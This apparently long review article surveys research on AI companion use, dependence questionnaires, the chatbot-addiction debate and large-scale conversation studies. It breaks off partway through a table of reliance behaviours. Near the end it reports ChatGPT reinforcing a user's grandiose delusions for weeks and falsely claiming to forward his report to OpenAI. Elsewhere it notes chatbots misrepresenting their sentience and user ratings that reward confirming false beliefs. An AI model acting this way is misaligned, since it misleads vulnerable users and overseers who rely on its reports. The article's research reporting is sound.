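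A story can also turn into companionship without anyone saying so. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 people in relationships with AI companions. Four said the relationship had grown out of creative work such as writing and role-play, and three said it had begun with practical tasks such as job applications. One respondent in the Stanford survey valued the characters for collaborative writing that would have been too embarrassing to do with people, and added that they also provided "a sense of friendship that I don't really feel with people". The topic model classified this answer as creative writing. If Ruth began staying up after each chapter to talk to the widow about her day, the widow's manner might not change, and a log of the conversation would not mark where the story stopped.

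The character a user plays may be partly a version of that user. Bhat's *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* identifies "identity projection" as a recurring pattern in an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users.

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by leaving out role-play, as Nguyen and colleagues did with transcripts that contained only storytelling. That makes sense for studying companionship, but the people left out are not necessarily safe, because the stories themselves harm some people.

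*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. In 125 entries, the largest group, people were absorbed in role-play in fictional worlds. In another 86 they were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 they could not stop pursuing questions. The rest did not give enough detail to classify. One person in the role-play group wrote of having "no real interest in anything beyond using the bots". Another spent whole days reading about invented characters while schoolwork suffered. A few had struggled with excessive daydreaming for years and found the app made the daydreams more vivid.

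The role-play and companionship groups differed in their symptoms. Among entries that mentioned any symptom, 66% of the role-players said that the activity dominated their thoughts, compared with 47% of those attached to a companion. Difficulty managing emotions was more common in the companionship group, at 36% against 17%. These percentages come from people who already considered themselves addicted, so they don't show how often role-play leads to problems. Many entries fitted both descriptions. One person had grown attached to several characters but wrote mainly about the characters' story arcs, and three coders agreed after discussion to put that entry in the role-play group.

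### Several roles at once

Even when no fiction is involved, a single label often leaves out much of what a person does with a chatbot. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study used a character as a confidant, friend and adviser. She told it about her boyfriend, her sexuality and her personality, and kept asking for its opinion even though it was sometimes harsh. Another used a character called Psychologist as a therapist and as an adviser on how to support a boyfriend. A respondent in the Stanford survey used characters to vent, practise foreign languages, chat with figures from favourite games and get through panic attacks, which the characters apparently handled "better than humans do".

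It's hard to say what this last person mainly uses the app for. A researcher who had to choose might pick entertainment, because games presumably take up more of the person's time than panic attacks do. But losing access to the app would matter most during a panic attack, so the role that takes up most of someone's time may not be the one they depend on most.

The keyword question improves on a single-role question by letting people report several roles, but it still treats the roles as a list. Owen's chatbot became his adviser and his company at about the same time, and each role may strengthen the other. He trusts its advice partly because it is the one he confides in, and he talks to it every night partly because he always has another decision to make. A list of "adviser" and "friend" would not show this connection, since it would also describe someone who asked a chatbot for recipes on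 some days and gossiped with it on others.

### Finer classifications

Researchers have also tried to divide companionship into more specific roles, mainly because the risks seem to differ. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026), an opinion article that reviews earlier research, distinguishes three kinds of substitute. A chatbot that replaces a therapist may give confident but false clinical guidance, agree with a distorted belief that a therapist would challenge, and be unable to summon help in a crisis. One that replaces a friend may take time from human friendships. One that replaces a romantic partner may make human partners seem inattentive, and may keep people who fear rejection from finding out whether the fear is justified.

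Grohol treats these as ideal types and accepts that real use moves between them. The article's most useful distinction, which applies to all three, is whether a lonely person uses a companion as a bridge back to other people or as a retreat from them. We can tell which Owen is doing from what happens to his other friendships, but not from the fact that his chatbot is a friend to him.

People also consult chatbots about their relationships with other people. For *Chat, Should I Leave Him?* (2026), Tseng and Liang collected 90 prompts from 25 people who asked for advice on sex, dating and relationships, and interviewed 17. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, reports that these people imagined the chatbot in roles including interpreter, therapist and executive, and that each role had its own benefits and harms. The sample is too small to show how common each role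 is. Participants knew about some of the risks, including flattery and overreliance, and adjusted their prompts to avoid them.

People may also need an AI relationship adviser less over time. About half of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of AI advice on communicating with others, saw little or no effect on their relationships, but most of them wanted to keep using it. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage on their own. One man described AI as a tutor that had taught him to notice hints when he was approaching his girlfriend. A drop in use can mean that a tutor has succeeded, but it might mean disappointment for someone who wanted a friend. Usage figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the system's role.

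*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed classification of roles. The researchers gathered 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and had a language model extract 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion. The model then completed the sentence "AI is like [role] because [reason]" for each exchange, and the researchers grouped the results into ten roles. Friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%) were the most common, followed by coach (13%). The others were guardian, therapist, artist, twin, soulmate, philosopher and caretaker.

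The harms that users described varied with the role. They more often described emotional upset and boundary violations with friends, romantic partners and soulmates, and unsafe advice and controlling or aggressive behaviour with coaches, guardians and caretakers. Philosophers and artists were linked to echo chambers and manipulation. "Twins", companions that seemed to resemble the user closely, were linked to confusion about identity.

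Agarwal and colleagues also looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. One of these, disruption of daily life, appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with most other roles. This is surprising because romantic companions attract most of the public concern. A coach may affect work and personal goals more directly than a lover does, or people who seek out a coach may already have disrupted lives and mention them in their posts. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and it didn't account for how relationships changed over time.

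A more basic reason for caution about the percentages is that the language model assigned only one role to each exchange, even when several applied. It labelled one companion a guardian on the basis of a single piece of advice about not rubbing irritated skin. It also found 10,852 harms and 11,245 benefits, an average of more than one of each per exchange, which suggests that its threshold for counting them was low. The researchers count a benefit, a harm and two signs of addiction in one user's account of sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ending up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work".

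## Can questionnaires and clinical assessment tell healthy reliance from harmful reliance?

Someone who can't concentrate at work because of an AI boyfriend may be addicted or may just be enjoying a new romance. To tell the difference, psychologists often use a *scale*, a questionnaire that turns a person's answers into a score. Researchers have published at least seven scales of problematic chatbot use, each of which takes a few minutes to complete. The scores are harder to interpret, because researchers have mostly compared these scales with other questionnaires and much less with actual problems in people's lives.

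### How researchers build and check a scale

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scale of dependence on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and tested it on 526 people in the UK. The scale has two sets of six statements. *Instrumental dependency* covers tasks and decisions, with statements such as feeling less sure of a decision without the chatbot. *Relationship dependency* covers company, with statements such as treating the chatbot as a real companion. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so the total for each set ranges from 6 to 36.

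Owen would probably score high on both. Ruth might score higher on relationship dependency than her situation warrants, because one item is about sharing details of one's private life, and she tells the chatbot about her mother.

A scale is *reliable* if it gives consistent results. One check is to give it to the same people twice. Another, which needs only one sitting, is a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For k items that vary about equally and have an average correlation of r with one another,

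α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With six items and an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 3 / 3.5, or about 0.86. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this value for each half of the LLM-D12 among 386 people in Spain, in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*. A high alpha shows that the items have something in common, but not what it is. Six rewordings of "I enjoy using ChatGPT" would also have a high alpha, though they would measure enjoyment rather than dependence.

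Researchers test a scale's *validity* to find out what it measures, ideally by comparing scores with an outside criterion such as a clinician's diagnosis or an employer's record of missed shifts. Tran and colleagues found that people with higher dependency scores also scored higher on a short internet addiction questionnaire and on questions about trust in their chatbot. But each person answered all the questions in one survey, and someone who worries about screen time may score high on both the dependency and addiction questionnaires without having a serious problem. The researchers also left out people who neither used a chatbot regularly nor felt dependent on one, so the results don't show how the scale works for casual users.

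A *cut-off* is the score at which researchers start to count someone as having a problem. To choose one well, they need a group of people whose condition they have established by other means. They can then see how many real cases each possible cut-off would catch and how many healthy people it would wrongly include. Lowering the cut-off raises both numbers. The LLM-D12's scoring instructions in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) contain no cut-off. This suits the scale because, as Tran and colleagues explain, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

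Other researchers' estimates of how many people are dependent vary widely. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026) cites two studies that found rates of 17% among Chinese adolescents and 33% among undergraduates in Zimbabwe. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a third study, in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed "light to moderate dependence". The studies surveyed different populations, but they also used different questionnaires and thresholds. Classifying three-quarters of users as dependent does little to identify the few who need attention.

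### What the main scales measure

| Scale | What it measures | Something it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Signs resembling those of gaming addiction | Losing interest in activities one used to enjoy |
| LLM-D12, instrumental half | Dependence for tasks and decisions | Feeling less sure of decisions without the chatbot |
| LLM-D12, relationship half | Dependence for company | Treating the chatbot as a real companion |
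| Affective Dependence Scale, adapted for chatbots | Emotional need for a chatbot | Being unable to bear losing access |
| AI Attachment Scale | Closeness to AI, use of AI in place of people, and moral regard for AI | Feeling connected to AI and comforted by it |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | How often one lacks company |
| Lubben Social Network Scale | Contact with family and friends, and help from them | How many friends one could call on for help |

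Yu and colleagues based the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale on the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which lists that disorder as a condition needing more research. They tested the 11 items on 1,040 adults in Taiwan, and found that scores rose with depression and with time spent on ChatGPT. Each item has four possible answers, so scores can run from 11 to 44. (Vasiliu gives the maximum as 55, which would require five.)

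Tran and colleagues object that such questionnaires usually measure every sort of reliance on a single scale. Someone who uses a chatbot all day to work faster may get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. The LLM-D12 avoids this problem as long as researchers keep its task and relationship scores separate. If they add the two, an accountant who scores 30 for tasks and 10 for relationships gets the same total as a lonely student who scores 10 for tasks and 30 for relationships.

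Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published the Affective Dependence Scale in 2022 to measure dependence on other people. Researchers running chatbot trials have since reworded its items to refer to a chatbot. Some items transfer badly, such as one about feeling an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot becomes distant. Unlike human partners, chatbots seldom become distant unless their maker changes the model.

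Kasturiratna and Hartanto designed the AI Attachment Scale for AI from the start. They developed its 15 items in five studies with 1,259 people, according to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*. One part of the scale measures *social substitution*, or turning to AI in place of people, which is close to displacement. But it records a person's own impression of what AI has replaced. If Owen believes he lost his friends because of a quarrel, his answers will reflect that belief whether or not it is true.

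Researchers also need measures unrelated to chatbots so they can compare users with everyone else. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how people feel about their relationships, while the Lubben Social Network Scale measures the relationships themselves, including how many relatives and friends a person sees regularly and could talk to about private matters. Scores on the six-item Lubben scale run from 0 to 30, and researchers commonly treat a score below 12 as a sign of isolation. Using both scales makes sense because a person can have a large family and still be lonely, or see two people a month and be content. Owen would presumably score low on the Lubben scale.

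### Scores without an outside check

Choosing among the chatbot scales is harder than the table suggests, because researchers often use a scale for something it doesn't measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 20 of them on students, and compared what each study set out to investigate with the items it used. Of the seven studies of cognitive overreliance (the habit of letting AI do one's thinking) whose items were classified, only two used items that mainly measured it, while three used items about addiction or compulsion. Of six studies of emotional dependence, only one used items that matched.

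A single scale can also measure several things at once. In one study that Dagnino and colleagues examined, the "AI dependence" score combined having difficulty stopping, comparing ChatGPT to an intimate friend, and preferring to use ChatGPT to find information. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is better than a search engine would gain points for the last. Another scale has a part called "functional dependence" that mostly measures trust in the chatbot's answers, although addiction researchers normally use that phrase for dependence that interferes with daily life.

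None of these scales can be tested against a diagnosis, because neither main psychiatric classification includes a disorder of chatbot use. Researchers could still test them against signs of impaired daily life, such as whether high scorers lose jobs or fail courses. Vasiliu judges the evidence so far to be mostly from single surveys and "without clinical correlates". The Zimbabwean study did find that students with higher addiction scores had worse academic results, but students who are already failing may turn to a chatbot for help.

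Several scales include items about lost sleep or neglected work, which help somewhat, but the answers are still self-reported and collected at the same time as the rest. Someone who has started to feel guilty about a chatbot may blame it for a bad night's sleep that had another cause.

### Young adults who called themselves dependent

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared several scales with people's own judgment of whether they were dependent on chatbots. In the summer of 2025 they surveyed 290 people in the US, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week. They recruited some through a newsletter for interns and others through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants wrote what they thought it meant to depend on a chatbot, then said whether they felt dependent themselves. Seventy-four agreed that they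 did.

Participants also rated items from existing scales, including the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale and the Affective Dependence Scale. On average, even the 74 disagreed with the items meant to detect dependence. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match what young people experience as dependence, and they want new measures that start from users' own accounts.

The mismatch is real but smaller than it sounds. The researchers removed overlapping items and standardised the answer options, so nobody received a score on the original scales. The 74 answered on the "disagree" side overall, which is not the same as falling below an established cut-off. They also scored higher than the others on several items. For example, their median rating for becoming fully absorbed in chatbots was 3 out of 4, compared with 1 for everyone else.

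Patterns of use were more informative. People who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week. Feeling dependent correlated with frequency of use (0.53) and with increasing use over time (0.35), but only weakly with the length of a typical session (0.17). Frequent use may therefore be a better sign of dependence than long sessions, at least for general-purpose assistants.

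The scale items that distinguished the two groups correlated with feeling dependent at 0.39 to 0.50, slightly lower than frequency but higher than change in use. A complete scale would probably do better than its individual items, so these results don't show that frequency is a better measure than the scales. Like any usage figure, frequency also doesn't show what role the chatbot plays.

The two groups hardly differed in their ratings of statements that they found their use hard to control, had failed to cut down, or had damaged their relationships by using chatbots. At least half of the 74 gave these statements the lowest possible rating. Perhaps the scales were right, and these people relied heavily on chatbots and knew it but had not lost control. The questionnaire mentioned that some people depend on glasses to see, so "dependent" need not have meant anything bad.

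Their written answers make it hard to accept this explanation for everyone. One person had "completely depended" on AI to pass a maths class. A programmer's coding skills had begun to fade. Another felt a need to consult a chatbot before making a decision, much as Owen does, and someone else felt almost helpless without one. The survey's dependence scales had no items about losing skills or confidence in one's abilities, so they could easily have missed this kind of harm. The LLM-D12, which Milton and colleagues didn't use, would have detected at least some of the lost confidence.

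Only five of the 74 said they used chatbots for reasons related to companionship, so the study is much more informative about Owen's habit of checking his decisions than about his use of a chatbot for company in the evenings.

### The dispute over addiction

Most of the chatbot scales treat harmful reliance as a kind of addiction. Psychiatrists recognise some addictions that involve no drug. Both main psychiatric classifications include gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization's also includes gaming disorder. Researchers have adapted criteria from these disorders, from substance addiction and from earlier scales for smartphones and social media. One study of companion chatbots included seven items from a scale of fast-food addiction.

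Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux criticised this practice in a 2025 paper that rejects the idea that people are becoming "AIholic". According to Vasiliu, they argue that there is no convincing evidence that chatbot use leads to impaired control, distress or serious harm in daily life. Without that evidence, using a scale to label people as addicted may treat ordinary behaviour as an illness, as part of a moral panic about a new technology.

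A person could score highly on an addiction scale without being ill, because its criteria can also describe ordinary behavior. In drug addiction, *tolerance* means needing a larger dose for the same effect, but a person may use a chatbot more each month because they keep finding new uses for it. *Withdrawal* is the suffering that follows when someone stops. An office worker who feels anxious during a ChatGPT outage may only be worried about a report due at five. *Salience* means that an activity dominates a person's thoughts, as music does for a keen violinist before a concert.

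Vasiliu, who takes a position between the two sides, also points out a problem of circularity. If researchers replace "smartphone" with "chatbot" in an addiction scale, some people will agree with the items, and the result will look like chatbot addiction. But the researchers assumed the structure of an addiction when they wrote the items, so finding it in the answers is weak evidence of a separate disorder. The answers may reflect a broader problem with internet use that happens to involve a chatbot.

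Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) are among those who take the idea of addiction seriously. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, they concede that existing fears stem mainly from public anxiety and lack good evidence, but argue that researchers should still investigate them. They identify features that could make ChatGPT hard to leave. For example, it responds respectfully to almost anything, remembers earlier conversations and demands little in return. They also accept that using it for company is not inherently addictive. Because they use "addiction" for a tendency, without applying formal diagnostic criteria, they disagree with the critics less than the word suggests.

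People who say they can't stop provide more direct evidence. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to sort posts from two Reddit communities about the dangers of AI. They found 176 posts mainly about addiction, dependency or displaced relationships, and 153 about relapse, recovery and support. In one post, a person described being addicted for about a year during a period of isolation, until a disturbing reply from the chatbot gave them a reason to stop. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that another team examined 318 posts about teenagers' chatbot use and found all six standard components of behavioural addiction, including relapse and withdrawal.

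These posts are evidence that some people lose control of their use, which the critics say researchers have not convincingly shown. But forum posts can't be used to estimate how many people do. Finding the six components across 318 posts also doesn't show that any one teenager had all six.

A review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in late 2026 was closer to the critics' view. According to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, two of them preprints. They concluded that the studies showed only a wide range of involvement, not true attachment or a distinct addiction.

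The reviewers used a strict standard for attachment. In classical attachment theory, people want to stay close to the person they are attached to, turn to that person in distress, draw enough security from them to explore the world, and suffer when separated. Enjoying someone's company or talking to them every day doesn't meet this standard. Owen turns to his chatbot in distress, but this has hardly made him more willing to explore. For addiction, the reviewers looked for signs such as loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm.

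The review gives more reason to doubt confident labels than to rule out addiction. The original records of its literature search had not survived, so Impram and colleagues reconstructed the set of studies, which they don't present as exhaustive. Few of the studies were designed to test all the criteria for attachment or addiction, so most couldn't confirm that all the criteria were met. One of the 12 found that 90% of a group of student Replika users felt lonely and that 90% felt at least moderately supported by the chatbot. Those figures are compatible with healthy reliance, harm, or some of each.

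Judging by the posts, a minority of users probably have serious trouble controlling their use, but no one has yet shown that the scales can reliably identify these users or that they share a distinct disorder. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a test for one possible disorder, "AI attachment dysregulation". The test would measure how badly people cope when a particular AI relationship has to change, and check whether this predicts lasting distress or disruption better than general dependence on AI does. The condition would be worth naming only if this measure were the better predictor.

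### What a clinician can add

A clinician can help someone whose chatbot use is causing trouble without first deciding whether chatbot addiction exists. Vasiliu suggests four signs of problematic use: the person has tried and failed to cut down; their work, studies or social life has suffered; they rely on the chatbot to manage their moods; and they carry on although they know it is doing harm. Vasiliu offers these as a tentative guide for clinicians and researchers, not as diagnostic criteria, and says the framework still needs evidence.

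Relying on a chatbot to manage one's mood is the weakest of the four signs on its own. Ruth does this whenever she talks to one about her mother and feels calmer. It is more worrying alongside the other signs, which concern control and damage to the person's life.

A clinician interviewing Owen could ask when he last made a decision without the chatbot, and what happened. If he had tried to stop using it, the clinician could ask how long he lasted and whether he went back because he was anxious or because he needed a recipe. A scale would record the same answer for both. The clinician could also ask about his sleep, his work, and whether he still enjoys anything else. The clinician would also need to ask what his distress is about, because it could be about the chatbot, his friends, or being told that he has a problem.

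It also matters whether Owen's depression came before his chatbot use. If he was already depressed when he downloaded the app, he may be using the chatbot to cope with an illness that needs its own treatment. Taking it away could then leave him just as depressed, with less comfort. Vasiliu warns that current diagnostic methods often fail to distinguish problematic internet use that results from another disorder from use that is itself the main problem.

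Vasiliu describes a case that shows how a clinician might work with a chatbot's role. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had given ChatGPT the looks and personality of a woman he idolised, and over time he created five virtual lovers based on her. He spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he couldn't stop thinking about her. The treatment did not require him to give up the chatbot, but he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and to leave romance out of the conversations. His condition gradually improved over the next ten days, though a single case over so short a time isn't enough to show that the new role caused the improvement.

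Clinical terms are not yet settled enough for two psychiatrists to be sure they mean the same thing by them. Vasiliu defines dependence as frequent use and a felt need for the chatbot, which may involve no impairment. But the same review ranks dependence as one step more severe than problematic use, which by definition involves impairment or distress. Owen could therefore be dependent and perfectly well under the definition, but not under the severity ranking.

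An interview also relies on what the patient notices and is willing to admit. Some of the most specific observations in Milton and colleagues' survey came from people describing someone else, such as an acquaintance who paused every conversation to look things up with AI, or a parent who asked a chatbot when their children should go to bed. With Owen's permission, a clinician could talk to his sister, who might remember whether he stopped calling her before he downloaded the app.

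## What can conversation records show?

Owen's sister might remember when he stopped calling, but she has never seen what he writes to the chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot has two kinds of records. *Usage data* cover when and how often Owen opens the app, how long he stays and how long ago he signed up. The *content* is what he and the chatbot write to each other. An analyst with only the usage data would know a good deal about Owen's habits but very little about the role the chatbot plays in his life.

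### Times and totals

Ruth's and Owen's usage data might be almost identical, and any difference could mislead. If Ruth signed up in January and Owen in May, she would look like the more committed user. Login times and session lengths are just as ambiguous. Someone who logs in at three in the morning could be lonely or working a night shift. A two-hour session might be one absorbing conversation or an app left open.

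Usage data are more informative about changes in one person. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who felt dependent reported larger increases in use. They answered from memory, but a company could check its logs. Suppose Owen deletes the app every Sunday night and reinstalls it by Tuesday. Even if he never mentions this to the chatbot, a month of timestamps would suggest that he is trying and failing to stop, though they wouldn't show what draws him back.

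The content of conversations can help explain why people use a chatbot so much, in ways that session lengths alone cannot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the messages of people who developed false beliefs in conversation with chatbots. Some of them exchanged tens of thousands of messages within a few months. For each message, the researchers counted how many more followed in the same conversation, allowing for how far through the conversation the message came. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. It was more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Romance may keep people talking, or people may declare love only in conversations they already mean to continue.

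### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab carried out an early large study of conversation content, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. Each classifier used a language model to check for one thing, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name like "honey".

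Five of the study's 25 classifiers looked for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 looked for specific behaviour by the user, the chatbot or both, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The researchers ran a specific classifier only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation. This saved a lot of computing, but if the broad classifiers missed a conversation, the study counted it as containing no pet names or affection, even if it did.

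The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected spoken conversations to be more emotional. They selected the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day, repeated this on later days, and followed everyone selected. For comparison, they drew a random sample of voice users.

The heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample, sometimes more than twice as often. But among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The emotional signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in over half of their conversations.

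The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth may have included different people each time. Those who sought support most often may not have been those who expressed the most affection. The small group of emotional users may therefore be several small groups, with ChatGPT playing a different role in each.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, concludes that emotional engagement is rare. It says the study covered nearly 40 million interactions, but that figure seems to count classifications, of which the full paper reports roughly 36 million. Rare use can still involve many people. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so one in a thousand would have been over 400,000.

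Phang and colleagues also ran a short survey on the ChatGPT website, and 4,076 people answered it. The researchers could compare the answers with the classifier results for about 400 of them. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend sought support from it, expressed affection towards it and attributed human qualities to it more often than other respondents did. This is evidence that conversations contain information about how a person sees the system's role. But the researchers compared group averages, so the result doesn't show that a classifier could identify which individuals regard ChatGPT as a friend. The survey also missed anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone, which is where Advanced Voice Mode first became available.

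To study change, the researchers took heavy users with at least 14 days of activity and calculated what share of each user's conversations triggered a given classifier each day. They fitted a straight line to each person's daily figures. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, while a minority sloped upwards. A straight line is a crude summary, because someone who sought a lot of support for a few weeks in the middle of the study and then recovered might have a slope near zero. The researchers also knew nothing about events in users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something like a divorce had caused an upward slope.

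### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

Emotional language is only one sign of a system's role. Owen's messages about whether to answer his sister might contain no affection. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is more relevant to his problem because it looks for conversations with Claude that could leave people less in charge of their own lives. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not true to their own values, or act against those values.

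One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. If they care about the forest, it might distort their value judgment by pressuring them to rank jobs above wildlife. Or it might distort their actions by drafting a public comment that does not express what they think. Relying on the system does not by itself count as this kind of harm. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, counts only if the person needs it to understand the world or to act on their values.

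A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, which they graded as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What might be distorted | Mild potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgments | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI |
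| Actions | The user asks "should I send this now?" | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. In tests, over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a grader that rated every severe case moderate would meet it. The screening also removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have been graded.

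Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and actions was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day.

The overall rate is low partly because many people use Claude for programming. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of these had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. A single rate for the whole service is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who uses Claude as Owen uses his chatbot.

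Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments, but they could detect one only if the user noticed and mentioned it in the same conversation. Owen, for example, might send his sister a cold reply the chatbot had written, regret it the next morning and apologise to her without ever telling the chatbot.

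Users seemed to like many of the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted or made judgments against their own values, which makes sense because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Training a model on such ratings could reward it for confirming users' false beliefs.

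Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers could not say what caused it. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if a better model makes fewer coding mistakes, programmers would submit fewer complaints, and emotional conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings.

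### Judging each conversation alone

The Claude study treated every conversation as if it came from a different person, so someone's grade could depend on how often they started a new chat. Suppose Owen starts a new chat each evening and asks one question, about a text to his sister on Monday and a request from his boss on Tuesday. Each conversation would probably get a grade of mild for actions. But if he asked the same questions in a single chat kept open all month, the record would show someone handing over many decisions in different areas of life, which is the definition of severe.

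A share of conversations can't be read as a share of people. About 1,140 conversations in the sample (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. They could have come from 1,140 people who each had one bad conversation, or from 57 people who had 20 each. A one-off reminder to check the facts might be enough for the first group, but the second would probably need more help.

Some people reveal a great deal in one conversation. The Claude study found 3,850 conversations with signs of moderate or severe reliance, including some in which users asked whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the 3,850, the user seemed to have no working support from other people, while in most, the user had some support, but it had gaps. The figures cover only people who described their situation to Claude, so they may not apply to those who rely on it just as heavily but never discuss it.

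A complete history can show how a conversation developed. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed over a million words that Allan Brooks had exchanged with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A long run of flags in one person's history is much harder to dismiss as a false alarm than a single flag.

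Even a complete history records only what the two sides wrote. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT told him it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. This was untrue, but a researcher with only the transcript might have believed it.

### Fourteen kinds of reliance and 35 harms

Researchers outside the companies seldom have access to histories like this. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents and simulated conversations instead. Court documents can contain detailed accounts of how a relationship with a chatbot changed, but they come from cases of alleged harm, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often similar relationships turn out well.

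Researchers can also ask users for their conversations. The data for Nguyen and colleagues' Taxonomy of Relational Risks, published in November 2026, came from an earlier study that surveyed 303 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, 167 of whom agreed to donate conversations. Nguyen and colleagues dropped people who had sent only screenshots, which left 155 transcripts. They then excluded 41 storytelling transcripts, leaving 114 from 110 people.

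The taxonomy lists reliance behaviours and harms separately, and the researchers drew both lists from earlier studies. Three to five people read each transcript and labelled every user turn, and a label counted only if a majority agreed. The table lists the 14 reliance behaviours, and its last column shows how well the best automated detector found each one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the user does | Times found | Transcripts | Best detector score |
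|---|---|---|---|
| Shares personal matters with the AI | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a companion and not just a tool | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its advice on personal matters | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort or emotional support | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge their feelings or important personal choices | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Gets upset when it departs from its expected character | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
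| Has a visible change of mood because of its words | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Says it relieves their loneliness | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
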